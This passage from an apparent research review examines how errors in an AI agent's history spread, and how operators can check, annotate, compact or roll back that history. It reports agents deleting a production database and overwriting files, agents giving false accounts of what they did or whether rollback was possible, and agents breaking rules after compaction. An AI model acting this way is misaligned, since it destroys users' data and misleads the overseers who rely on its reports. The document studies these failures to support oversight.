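| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

In both domains, every model found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best result was 63.2%, though that figure comes from only 38 failures. Even the best of these six models are more than three steps off about half the time, so an operator could treat their answers as suggestions about where to start reading. Models released since then may well do better.

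The models looked better at the simpler task of judging whether a run had failed at all, but their best scores were only about 2.5 points above what a judge would get by calling every run a failure. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that had really failed) with recall (the share of failed runs that were flagged). The best F1 was 69.9% in software engineering and 88.2% in computer use. Calling every run a failure would score about 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many runs in the benchmark are failures. In software engineering, five of the six models scored below that baseline.

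The two models also made opposite kinds of errors. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs. An operator who uses a judge model should first test it on runs with known outcomes, to learn whether it tends to flag good runs or miss failed ones.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a model called Scout to do the tracing. Scout has 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of what the largest judges have. They trained it on 1,904 labelled coding and terminal runs, first by having it imitate written explanations of the correct labels and then by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

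The researchers based most of Scout's reward on its accuracy on correct steps multiplied by its accuracy on wrong steps. Most steps in a run are correct, and averaging the two accuracies would have given Scout half marks for calling every step correct. With multiplication, a model that gives every step the same label, whether correct or wrong, gets zero for its step labels on a failed run. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether Scout judges the run as a whole correctly, which gives it something to learn from before it can find any mistakes.

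According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models do, including in science runs, a domain it wasn't trained on. The figures they discuss most are for a related job, choosing the best of several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Scout to choose raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, Scout raised it from 75.6% to 78.0%, compared with 77.4% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

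The first of these gains is impressive, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro there is about five tasks. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 500. Choosing among attempts is also easier than tracing, since it only requires telling a good run from a bad one, not finding where the bad one went wrong. Still, Scout's results are decent evidence that a few thousand carefully labelled runs can be more useful than a much larger model. An operator whose agent does the same kind of work every week could collect such labels by tracing its failures by hand and keeping the results.

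## How a mistake left in the context causes further mistakes

Several groups of researchers have tested whether one mistake causes the next by planting mistakes in a model's history and measuring what the model did afterwards. The model's later work usually gets worse, but by widely varying amounts, and the groups reached different conclusions about whether reasoning before answering protects a model.

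In 2023, Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues described how hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) can "snowball", with one mistake leading to more. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) defined context pollution as a model's tendency to rely too heavily on its own earlier replies.

### Errors planted in a running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and reports the new running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it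 would have been at most 95.5% (0.5^(1/15)). Its accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so it must have become less accurate on later turns.

The input gets longer every turn, so the fall could be due to context rot, the loss of accuracy that comes with a longer input even when everything in it is true. The input also fills up with the model's own mistakes, so the fall could be due to self-conditioning instead. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so that old errors weren't counted again. Any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history is due to length, and any further drop when the history contains errors is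 due to those errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with a clean history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long histories much better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was clean, but their accuracy still fell as the planted errors increased.

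Reasoning made a bigger difference than size. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the history may also help, because the model then thinks about each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and saw no references to earlier answers.

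That last detail limits how far the result applies to agents. In this task a model can safely ignore its old answers, because the dictionary and all the words are still in the context and it can add everything up again. An agent 200 steps into a job usually can't redo the job that easily.

Telling models to recheck their work did not help much. Google's Gemma3 models did better at first when they had to recheck the previous total on each turn, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

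### Failed actions in an agent's history

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). These figures come from reading logs, so they can't establish that self-conditioning caused the failures.

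In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) took unfinished ALFWorld runs, a quarter or half of the way through, and inserted up to three turns in which the agent tries an invalid action and gets an error message. These turns changed nothing in the simulated house and used none of the agent's remaining actions. For comparison, they also inserted neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, with the quarter-way figure first.

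| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra harm from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

The failures caused some extra harm beyond the effect of added length, but not much, and three failures did not clearly cause more extra harm than one. With three inserted turns, length alone caused about two-thirds of the damage.

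The gap in ordinary runs is 33 points, compared with two to four in the experiment. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because ordinary histories can contain many more than three failures. Still, a good part of the 33 points probably comes from hard tasks, which cause both the errors and the final failure.

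However, when the researchers deleted two of an agent's real failed turns, success rose by 14 to 20 points. The agent's own failures may well do more harm than planted ones, although deletion also shortens the history and was only possible in runs that already had two failures. All of these failures came with an error message, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a mistake does when the agent gets no such warning.

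### Wrong attempts at the same problem

The planted errors in the running sum were answers to earlier questions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a wrong solution to the problem the models had to solve. The researchers prompted each model to check this draft step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and write its own correct solution if the draft was wrong.

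Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The wrong drafts came from the three open models that did best on each set. They kept only the problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and each tested model tried every problem 16 times. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

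| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 78.3% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 79.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 78.5% | 43.4% |

The open models' scores fell a lot. GPT-5's drop is much less certain, because only 13 AIME problems met the selection rule and the drop amounts to 12 answers out of 208. Its score barely changed on two of the other three competition sets. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on the 2024 AIME problems with or without a wrong draft.

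Unlike the ALFWorld experiment, this one had no neutral text of the same length for comparison, so some of the loss could come from the longer prompt and the extra work of checking. These probably aren't the main causes, because correct drafts generally improved the results.

For some models, a wrong draft can lower accuracy even when the model knows the draft is wrong. In one test, Cheng and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on every set except MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. They also looked at only the attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. The two figures don't cover quite the same mix of problems, but keeping only the attempts with a correct verdict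 should have favored the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered much better, and on some sets they did better after rejecting a wrong draft than with no draft.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in the model's earlier turns and repeated it. The user asks a question, the history shows the model giving a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again without saying whether the answer was right. After five such turns, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems had fallen by 36% on average. On 43 problems about shapes and space, mistakes in the models' earlier turns reduced accuracy by 37%.

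Seven small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, took a graduate-level science test with four options per question. If wrong choices were random, a third would match the planted wrong answer. After two planted mistakes, 45% to 87% of the models' wrong choices matched it, and after five, 65% to 94%. Nam and colleagues' headline figure of "above 75%" holds for all seven models only after ten repetitions. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted mistakes was only weakly related to its accuracy with them.

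The models also answered more consistently as the number of planted mistakes grew. For 50 of the questions, Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers each and calculated the entropy of those answers, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 2 if it picks all four equally often. For Gemma-2-9B, entropy fell from 0.86 with no planted mistakes to 0.46 after two, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 1.16 with none to 0.48 after ten.

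Agreement between attempts is a less reliable sign of correctness when the attempts share a polluted history. If an operator restarts an agent ten times from the same history and takes a vote, the ten copies may agree because they have all read the same mistake. The attempts should start from a point before the mistake, or from scratch.

### Does reasoning protect a model or not?

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the harm, but Cheng and colleagues found large losses even though all their models reasoned. Neither the choice of models nor the treatment of old reasoning explains the difference, because both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and left old reasoning out of the history.

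The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. In the running sum, each step is easy, and a model can get the next total right by ignoring its old answers. In *Contextual Drag*, the mistake is a worked attempt at the current problem, the prompt includes an instruction to study it, and the problem is hard enough that strong models often fail. Reasoning seems to protect a model that can do its next step without the wrong material, and to protect it less if that material bears directly on the step, so the results don't have to conflict.

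Long runs include both kinds of work. Processing 500 separate invoices is fairly similar to the running-sum experiment, while a sixth attempt to fix the same bug is closer to the experiment in *Contextual Drag*. Neither experiment covers an agent that relies on an earlier result it has no reason to doubt, like the one that built a website in the wrong folder.

A model can often reach the right answer despite a single planted mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took chains of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, cut everything after it and made the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 28% of cases. In 27% the model found and fixed the error, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. These numbers depend heavily on the scoring method, since a simpler rule-based one put the share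 of wrong answers at 43%.

None of these experiments used the models that are current in late 2026, so these tables don't show how large the effect is today. But it isn't hard to measure. An operator can copy a few dozen saved runs, insert a typical mistake into half of the copies and a neutral passage of the same length into the other half, and compare how often each half succeeds.

### Why models follow their own mistakes

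The simplest explanation is that a language model learns to predict what text comes next, and a history full of wrong answers is most plausibly followed by another wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues connect this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at in-context learning, which would explain why increasing a model's size doesn't fix self-conditioning.

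If this is right, models should copy good examples as readily as bad ones, and they seem to. Nam and colleagues inserted a correct but unusual program into the history five times, presented as the model's own earlier answer. On three of five problems, all 50 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts were then identical. Without the example, it had produced between 3 and 27 different programs per problem.

A model may also treat its earlier statements as evidence. This is often sensible, since an agent that doubted everything in its history would never finish. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether models rely on their earlier answers by asking 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong filled in the first answer as if the model had given it, once as yes and once as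 no, so the two histories differed by a single token.

That token shifted the model's answer to the second question. Which way the answer shifted depended on how the two questions were related, so the model wasn't only repeating its last word, which would always have shifted it toward the same answer. Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The results show that earlier answers influence later ones, but not how often an agent's factual mistakes spread this way, because the questions were mostly matters of opinion and the models answered without reasoning.

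Models may give their own words more weight than a user's. In Nam and colleagues' test on controversial claims, models switched sides in 28% of responses when the history showed them taking the opposite position, but in only 18% when the user took it. The researchers had invented the models' earlier positions.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the best-known example from a long run. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the video game Pokémon Blue, in which the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original game. The agent mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for the tea.

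The Gemini agent's harness kept a list of goals in the context and replaced the record of its actions with a summary every 100 turns. According to the report, false beliefs about the game could get into both, which it calls "context poisoning", and could take a very long time to undo. The mistake about the tea came from the model's training, not from its history. But once a false belief is written down as a goal, the agent has a new reason to act on it at every later step. A second copy of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns to criticize the play and point out hallucinations, but the report lists it as another source of the fixations. In a later run, the prompt told the agent to play as someone completely new to the game. That avoided several false beliefs, though it may also have kept the agent from using some useful knowledge. Nobody reran the game from the same point with the false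 goal removed, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

*Contextual Drag* found that models still followed mistakes that were clearly labelled as wrong, so believing a mistake can't be the only reason they follow it. Results from the Game of 24 suggest that models keep part of a wrong draft's method even when they reject its answer. A solution to the puzzle can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and the operations at the branches, and the distance between two solutions is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Cheng and colleagues found that models' solutions were closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't, even if the prompt said the draft was wrong.

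This matches a pattern in the Villanova failures, where agents made a new plan but kept the old false belief. It also means repeated revision can be worse than starting again. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its own solution, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving with more attempts.

A model can also go wrong by committing to an answer before it has all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, a model might learn first that someone wants to know when he'll be ready for a snowball fight, then how many snowballs he makes per hour, and finally that some of them melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than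 when the model received the full instruction at the start. Giving all the pieces at once as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models that propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses when the real information arrives. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

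In a further test, the simulated user restated everything in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it got the same list without a prior conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the 14-point gap must come from what the conversation had left in its context.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies a similar design to systems that look up documents before answering. In some of them, much of the loss appears as soon as the question is reworded, before any conversation takes place. An agent that learns about its task file by file is in much the same position as Laban and colleagues' models, so it seems wise to put all the known requirements in the first message and have the agent read the files before it starts building.

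These explanations overlap, and a real run probably involves several at once. But repeating the last word can't explain Armstrong's results, and a failure to notice errors can't explain all of Cheng and colleagues' results.

### Training on planted mistakes

Training models on histories that contain mistakes might help. Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. They planted wrong answers in the prompts and rewarded the models for answering correctly anyway. When a model's own earlier turns contained mistakes, its accuracy was 43% higher in relative terms, or roughly 15 percentage points, than that of models given the same training without the planted mistakes. After a wrong suggestion from the user, it was 60% higher.

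The results behind the averages varied widely. With three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, improved from 4% to 34% on the graduate science test. The training made no real difference to Qwen3-4B's logical reasoning, though it helped a lot on questions about social situations. The 60% figure is also partly due to a weak comparison. In one case, ordinary training had cut a model's accuracy on one test from 72% to 14%, which made the alternative look especially good.

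The training mostly taught models to ignore mistakes that someone else had planted, which is a more important limit for long runs. Nam and colleagues report that the gains don't necessarily carry over to a model that makes repeated attempts and has to recover from its own errors.

Cheng and colleagues instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to imitate 40,000 examples of rejecting a wrong draft and then solving the problem without referring to it, and another 40,000 of accepting a correct draft. With a wrong draft in the context, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but on the other three competition sets it rose by only 2 to 7 points. All four scores were still well below the model's scores with no draft. The model also became worse at using correct drafts, which would be a drawback in an agent whose history is mostly right.

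Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had less success with imitation in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and models that caught an error often repeated it. The researchers attribute this to the difference between artificial errors and those that models make themselves. The other two results are consistent with this explanation, because Cheng and colleagues used wrong drafts that models had written, and reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. But the three studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the explanation is correct.

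Training agents to make fewer mistakes in the first place may be more effective. Wang and colleagues, who ran the ALFWorld experiment, added a reward for the share of an agent's actions that the environment could carry out. With this reward, Qwen3-8B's success rate on ALFWorld was 41.2%, compared with 31.2% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and failures took up 2.8% of its history instead of 8.7%. The cleaner history may explain part of the gain, but an agent that attempts fewer impossible actions also has more moves left for useful ones.

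## Deciding what to do with a mistake in the agent's history

A mistake that an operator finds partway through a run can be in the record, in the world, or in both. The record is everything in the agent's history: the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the receipts (the results its tools returned). The world is the actual state of the files, databases and services the agent acted on. Editing the history fixes only the record. In the git run, the record described a website inside a repository, but the pages were actually in the wrong folder, and editing the history would not have moved them.

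There are six basic choices, and only rolling back changes the world as well.

| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mistake | Nothing | The mistake and the evidence of it | The agent has already fixed it, or it did no damage |
| Add a correction beside it | Nothing | The mistake, now with a warning | The world is still wrong and the right answer is known |
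| Delete it from the history | The mistake and the evidence of it | Any effect on the world | The action changed nothing |
| Summarize the history | Most details, possibly including rules | Whatever the summary includes, and the world as it is | The history no longer fits in the context |
| Start afresh | The whole conversation | Files and everything else in the world | Someone has checked the files |
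| Roll back record and world | All work since the snapshot, good or bad | Anything the snapshot didn't cover | A complete snapshot exists from before the first mistake |

### The case for removal

Models tend to repeat mistakes in their context, so the obvious remedy is to remove them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* provides the broadest evidence for this, using real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the same messages with the full history and with shorter versions of it, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

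One-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies worked best, often beating the full history. Keeping only the last exchange often worked about as well as keeping the full history. Dropping all the model's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality a little, and dropping the user's messages too lowered it a lot. One reason so little history was enough is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

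A judge model found context pollution in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%). The researchers retested 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length in place of the earlier replies, and the pollution disappeared every time. This shows that length alone wasn't the cause, but the result is not very surprising, since a model can hardly carry over an error from a reply it never saw.

Some product guidance also favors removal. IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for its coding assistant Bob, warns that a corrective prompt may hide the problem for only one or two exchanges. Its "reliable fix" is to start a new task, which clears the conversation but keeps the project files.

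That advice works well for a chat, where a wrong reply is only text. But an agent may also have written the mistake into the project files, in which case starting a new task discards the history that explains the damage without repairing it. Deletion may have worked so well in the ALFWorld experiment because the failed actions had changed nothing in the simulated house, so the shortened history was still accurate.

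### When the world still holds the error

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the harder case, where the mistake also persists outside the agent's history. In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They used tools to work out what belonged in each slot, then committed a value. The researchers froze 319 runs about two-thirds of the way through, after the agent had committed a wrong value. They made four versions of each run's history and left the wrong value in the grid in all four.

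GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every version for up to 24 steps. Recovery is the share of the next few unfinished slots (usually three) that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counted as unfinished.

| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Truthful note added, with the correct value | 65.8% |
| Wrong action rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |

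The neutral note had no useful content but matched the truthful one in length, position and message role, so the truthful note's 15-point advantage can't come simply from adding a message. The researchers also padded the unedited and rewritten histories to the same length, and rewriting still led to a 6.4-point drop (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9).

Both the truthful note and the rewritten action contained the correct value, so an agent that only copied what it saw should have benefited from either. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that agents may use the history to work out what remains to be done and skip any slot that looks finished. That can't be the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the loss was on other slots.

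Most of the truthful note's benefit came from supplying the correct value. About 11.6 points of the 15.2-point gain were at the slot the note named. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. Flagging the wrong action without giving a replacement had no clear effect, so a note is unlikely to help much if the operator can only tell the agent that something is wrong.

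The experiment can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of who seems to be speaking, because the truthful note was a message from the user while the rewrite was in the agent's own action. Another limit is that most continuations used up all 24 steps, although the gap between the two edits was already there after six. Rewriting is also an extreme form of cleaning, because it records a success that never happened. Omitting the wrong action might do less harm, but the experiment didn't test that.

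### True and false receipts

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a database behind them. The researchers froze each run just after the agent's first successful change to the app data. They set the database to its state before or after the change and, regardless of which state they chose, gave the agent a receipt reporting either success or failure. The same two models continued each of the four combinations twice for 65 tasks, making 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

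| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A success receipt lowered the success rate by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 points when it was true. The success rates in the two cases with a true receipt differed by less than 4 points. An agent that knows a step failed can usually repeat it, so most of the harm seems to come from the agent not knowing about the failure.

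The agents didn't rely entirely on their receipts. When a receipt reported success but the change was missing, they sent the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was present. False failure receipts led to duplicate records, so a customer would be charged twice if the record were a payment. Among the tasks where the original step had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

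The effect may come partly from the receipts' wording, since the failure receipt stated explicitly that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's ordinary reply. For the original two models, the effect of a success receipt differed by 27 points between the two database states. With six more models added, the benefit of a success receipt clearly depended on the state of the database in six of the eight. A similar experiment on the grid task found a difference of only 3.9 points, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work.

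Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches on purpose, but they also counted a related problem in the 1,350 unedited runs behind the grid experiment. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those (37%), the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were accurate, since the tool had stored exactly what the agent sent. In AppWorld, all 72 successful writes the researchers checked had changed the database. A success receipt is therefore decent evidence that a change happened, but not that the change was correct.

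### What a summary can lose or invent

Harnesses routinely edit histories through compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Compaction can introduce a mistake even if the original history had none.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some ordinary work, and then was asked to do something that would break the rule. With the full history in the context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, they took the action it would have forbidden in 47% of runs.

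To confirm the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. GLM-5.1's good result also depended on which model wrote the summary. On a set of company-specific rules, it broke 7% with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Compaction reduced compliance with rules of this kind much more than with general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told.

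Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% is probably too high for a harness that allows more space. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke them in 28% of runs. But long runs go through compaction many times, and in another test violations reached 78% after four rounds. In Chen's main test, violations fell to zero when the harness stored the rule separately and put it back word for word after every compaction, which takes only about 47 tokens.

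Summaries can also record guesses as facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined summaries from the agent system OpenClaw on AppWorld tasks. Like most such systems, OpenClaw asks for summaries that include decisions and next steps as well as facts. Over two-thirds of the to-do items had no source in the tool results or the previous summary, compared with 3.4% of entries for exact identifiers such as names and numbers.

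In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to no. The summary wrongly described the request as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed the task in two of three runs.

Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs and traced 29 of them to an action that followed a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no source, 3 contradicted a tool result and 4 had support. They then used a judge model to delete entries without a source. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of AppWorld tasks the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 64% to 73%. Without compaction, it was 79%. The gains in three other settings were smaller.

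Entries without a source, though, were correct almost as often as entries with one, about 91% of the time compared with 92%. Deleting unsupported entries probably helps because the agent goes back to the original instruction, which these tasks always kept in view. An operator whose instructions arrive over many messages would need to preserve those messages too. The tracing relied on language models as annotators, so the count of 29 out of 35 is less certain than a human count would be.

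An agent can also lose a decision this way. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a coding session in which the agent had settled on a solution but hadn't started building it. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When they continued the session without compaction, the agent kept to its solution in all 15 runs.

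The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the harness's default summarizer couldn't access. Woolford and Suzuki's method keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, lists the kinds of material it removed, and lets the agent search the full history. With this method, the agent stuck to its solution about twice as often as with the default summary or another popular tool. This was one session with a fairly small model, and the researchers were testing their own design. Still, it makes sense to have an agent write important decisions, and the reasons for them, in a file or a visible message before the harness compacts anything.

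### Starting afresh or rolling back

A fresh start avoids having to choose what to cut, but it requires reliable notes outside the conversation. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result and went through 47 context resets. It kept its state in short files and had to cite a source for every number in them. After a reset, it read its latest checkpoint first, then the standing decisions and the plan. If its running journal was newer than the checkpoint, it followed the journal.

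This was a single project with no comparison, so it shows that an agent can keep working through many resets, not that resets improve results. A false entry in the files would also remain after each reset, much as the imaginary tea stayed in the Pokémon agent's list of goals. Somebody still has to look for such entries, though the sources make them easier to find.

Rolling back is the only option that can both remove a mistake from the agent's history and undo its effects outside that history. It requires a snapshot from before the first mistake, and restoring one can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. The plan may also have to change, since most of the Villanova failures began with a fault that a restored agent would have repeated.

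A rollback also erases the evidence that something failed, so the agent may repeat the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Esmail Gumaan of very small models, in which deleting a failed step and retrying from a clean history led to the most repeats of the failed call. Today's much larger models may behave differently. But a short note added after the rollback takes up almost no space, and the agent can learn from it what to avoid.

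An agent's account of whether a rollback is possible isn't reliable either. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

Another incident that month shows how quickly the options for correcting a mistake can disappear. The product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files.

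According to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, Windows renames a file when told to move it to a folder that doesn't exist. The first file therefore took the folder's intended name. Each later file took the same name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

Right after the failed command, all the files were still intact. Listing the directory would have shown that the folder was missing, and the agent could have created it and carried on. After the first move, someone could still have renamed the file back. After the second move, the first file was gone, and only a backup could restore it. Deleting the false belief from the agent's history would have prevented further losses, but it wouldn't have brought back the lost file.

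The agent's later explanation wasn't a reliable account of the damage. In the message that Gupta posted in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent guessed that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that the files were now in "an unknown location". If Ars Technica is right, the files no longer existed. These accounts depend on Gupta's own report, but the sequence fits how the Windows command works. A commenter on Slashdot noted that a backslash at the end of the folder name would have made the move fail with an error, and so protected the files without any change to the model.

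### A decision rule

1. Pause the agent and check the world directly. List the folder, query the database or look in the sent mail, and don't rely on the agent's summary or its receipts. Check both that each change happened and that it was the right one.

2. If the world is correct, the problem is only in the record. Leave a mistake that the agent has already dealt with. If the agent keeps returning to it, delete it or start a new session with the original task, the rules and the checked files.

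3. If the world is wrong and a snapshot from before the first mistake covers everything affected, roll back both the record and the world. Correct the plan if that is where the mistake began, and add a note about what failed.

4. If a rollback isn't possible but a repair is, keep the history and add a truthful note with the wrong action, the current state and the correct value. If nobody knows the correct value, finding it is the next task. Update the note once the repair is done, or the agent may repeat it.

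5. If it isn't clear whether an action took effect, don't let the agent retry it yet. A payment that timed out may still have gone through.

6. If the damage is permanent, keep the agent paused and give a person the full history. Whoever has to apologize for the email needs to know exactly what it contained.

7. Avoid compaction until the record matches the world. If the context is about to run out, store the rules and the list of unrepaired errors outside the summary and put them back word for word.

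## Passing work and memory between agents

After compaction, an agent continues its own work and usually still has the original task in its context. An agent that takes over from another may have only that agent's final message. The first agent may have found a figure on a single web page and treated it as uncertain. If its message gives only the figure, the second agent can't tell it from a carefully checked one.

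Repetition makes the figure seem even more reliable. Once three agents have used it, it appears in three documents, and a fourth agent that compares them will find that they agree. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a shared-feed experiment in which acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether the group decided by majority vote or through a judge model that could read the original material. The paper is about manipulation, but an honest mistake can spread in the same way.

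### One wrong figure and three agents

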